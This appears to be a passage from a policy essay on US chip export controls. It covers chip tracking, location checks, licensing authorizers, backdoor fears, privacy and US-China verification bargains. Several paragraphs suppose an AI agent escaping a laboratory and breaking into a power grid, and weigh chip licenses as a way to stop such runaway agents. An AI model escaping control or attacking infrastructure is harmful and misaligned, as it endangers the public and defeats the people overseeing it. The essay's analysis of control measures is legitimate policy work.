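The evidence for tracking is also stronger. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary from the conservative Heritage Foundation, complains that "we have no idea" where the most important chips go. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on December 3 that he believed smugglers were taking computers with his company's chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Tracking also seems feasible, since Nvidia has privately assured a congressman that it could track its chips, though never in writing, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026).

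Some critics accept the aim but doubt the method. CSIS thinks hardware requirements cannot replace investigators, intelligence sharing and inspections abroad. It says leaders of the Bureau of Industry and Security have also called for more legal authority, investigative capacity and international coordination. CSIS wants the government's standards agency to test proposed mechanisms before Congress requires them. Testing first seems sensible for stronger controls, but less necessary for inspections, which officials already understand.

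The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which studies security legislation, warns that location checks could create new weaknesses in the chips and the systems they power. Foreign buyers may also suspect that the chips contain deliberate backdoors. In the 1990s, the US National Security Agency backed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted communications while leaving the government a way to read them. Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation fought it, and foreign companies sold alternatives. *International Security Applications* mentions speculation that the same agency had secretly weakened two American encryption standards.

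It proposes an open design that experts from rival countries can inspect, or one that they create together and must justify choice by choice. This would make a backdoor harder to hide, but it would take longer than adapting a commercial design. It would not protect the authorizer from attack. A thief with the authorizer's keys could unlock chips but not stop them. To stop them, an attacker would have to keep the authorizer from issuing licenses until the old ones expired. If every license needed signatures from five states, disabling one state's signing system would be enough.

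**Privacy.** A location check tells the authorities where a data center is, which an honest owner may not mind. Reports on what chips are doing are more sensitive, since they could reveal a company's research or a government's plans. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that location checks protect privacy and do not enable surveillance. *International Security Applications* promises more broadly that users would always know what they were proving and could refuse an unlawful request. That promise is convincing if users can refuse without penalty, but if an authorizer renews licenses only for users who provide evidence, anyone who refuses will soon have no working chips.

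*International Security Applications* acknowledges that a global system for controlling computing could give governments great power to pursue their own interests. It proposes restricting only specialized AI chips, leaving personal devices alone, and writing protections into national laws or even constitutions. It adds that governments will impose some oversight anyway if they conclude that AI is as dangerous as nuclear technology, and that chips could make this oversight less intrusive.

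A government that inspects data centers to verify compliance needs staff, warrants and cooperation from other countries, which limit how many people it can target. Licensing, however, would let it cut off thousands of customers with one instruction. Legal protections would help, but only against governments that obey their own courts, and a foreign customer may have no right to appear in those courts.

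Importing states might accept a system in which they held some of the keys. The Stanford memo considers a bargain in which the United States guarantees access to its best AI in return for commitments on safety, but notes that many countries don't regard Washington as a credible long-term partner. A key would be a better guarantee than a promise because, if one signature were enough to license a chip, a country with a key could keep its own chips running whatever Washington did. But Washington could then stop an agent on those chips only if that country agreed.

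The memo also shows why countries may be reluctant to accept this bargain. In many countries, people who discuss AI sovereignty worry far more about economic dependence and foreign control than about rogue agents. They would have to accept a new form of dependence to prevent a danger they consider remote. A serious attack by an escaped agent might change their minds, but a rushed agreement afterward would probably favor whichever country already controlled the chips.

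### Rules that states impose and rules they share

The Chip Security Act is a control that one state would impose on others. American officials would choose the method and the destinations, and China would have no say. This kind of control can start quickly, but the target has strong reasons to evade it or build its own chips. China objected as soon as the plan to put the three measures in the defense bill became known, as *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July.

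Under a mutual arrangement, the United States and China would submit to the same checks. *International Security Applications* describes two main forms. In the first, states use chips to prove they are following agreed norms, and retaliate by ordinary means if a state cheats. In the second, the chips themselves enforce shared rules that no state can change alone.

Verification is probably easier for rivals to accept because it gives neither side a way to stop the other's chips. It may also be more stable, because a state that catches its rival cheating can stop complying at once, without first having to unlock chips that enforce the rules. But verification cannot stop a runaway agent, so someone would still have to switch it off.

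Licenses could have a narrower use in such an agreement. Suppose China or the United States reports losing 5,000 chips. The other country cannot tell whether the chips are really lost or are running in a secret data center, but this no longer matters if both countries can confirm that nobody is issuing licenses for them.

Whether either state would keep its word depends on what it thinks it could gain. *International Security Applications* imagines two blocs that value winning an AI race at 1.5 times the present balance of power. If breaking the agreement first gives a 75 percent chance of winning, a 10 percent risk of catastrophe could be enough to make both keep it. A simplified version gives a similar answer. If the present balance is worth 1, victory is worth 1.5, and defeat and catastrophe are both worth 0, then breaking the agreement is worth

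0.75 × 1.5 × (1 − *c*)

where *c* is the chance of catastrophe. This is less than 1 only if *c* is more than about 11 percent. A leader who put the risk at 2 percent would break the agreement, so the result depends on whether leaders take the danger seriously. It also depends on how well the checks work, because cheating is more tempting when it is likely to go unnoticed.

The United States and China have so far agreed on much less. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes Senate Democrats pressing President Trump over his dealings with President Xi as the two met.

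The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but gave no details. China said both countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. The written statements released after the talks did not include that commitment, as Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026).

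Neither government is known to have proposed verification through chips in these talks. A promise of "human control" would also be hard to verify, since a chip cannot detect whether an officer understood a recommendation before approving it. The incident channel could be useful much sooner and needs no new hardware. If an agent escaped from an American laboratory and broke into a Chinese power grid, Washington could warn Beijing before investigators there mistook the intrusion for a deliberate attack. The warning would be more credible if it came before China had found the intrusion.

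American export controls could make a later agreement on chips harder to reach. They would provide experience with attestation and location checks, which a mutual system would also need. But if Chinese officials come to see those features mainly as American tools for keeping chips out of China, they will have less reason to trust them in their own chips. A shared system would probably have to start with a design that Chinese engineers had helped write and could test themselves.
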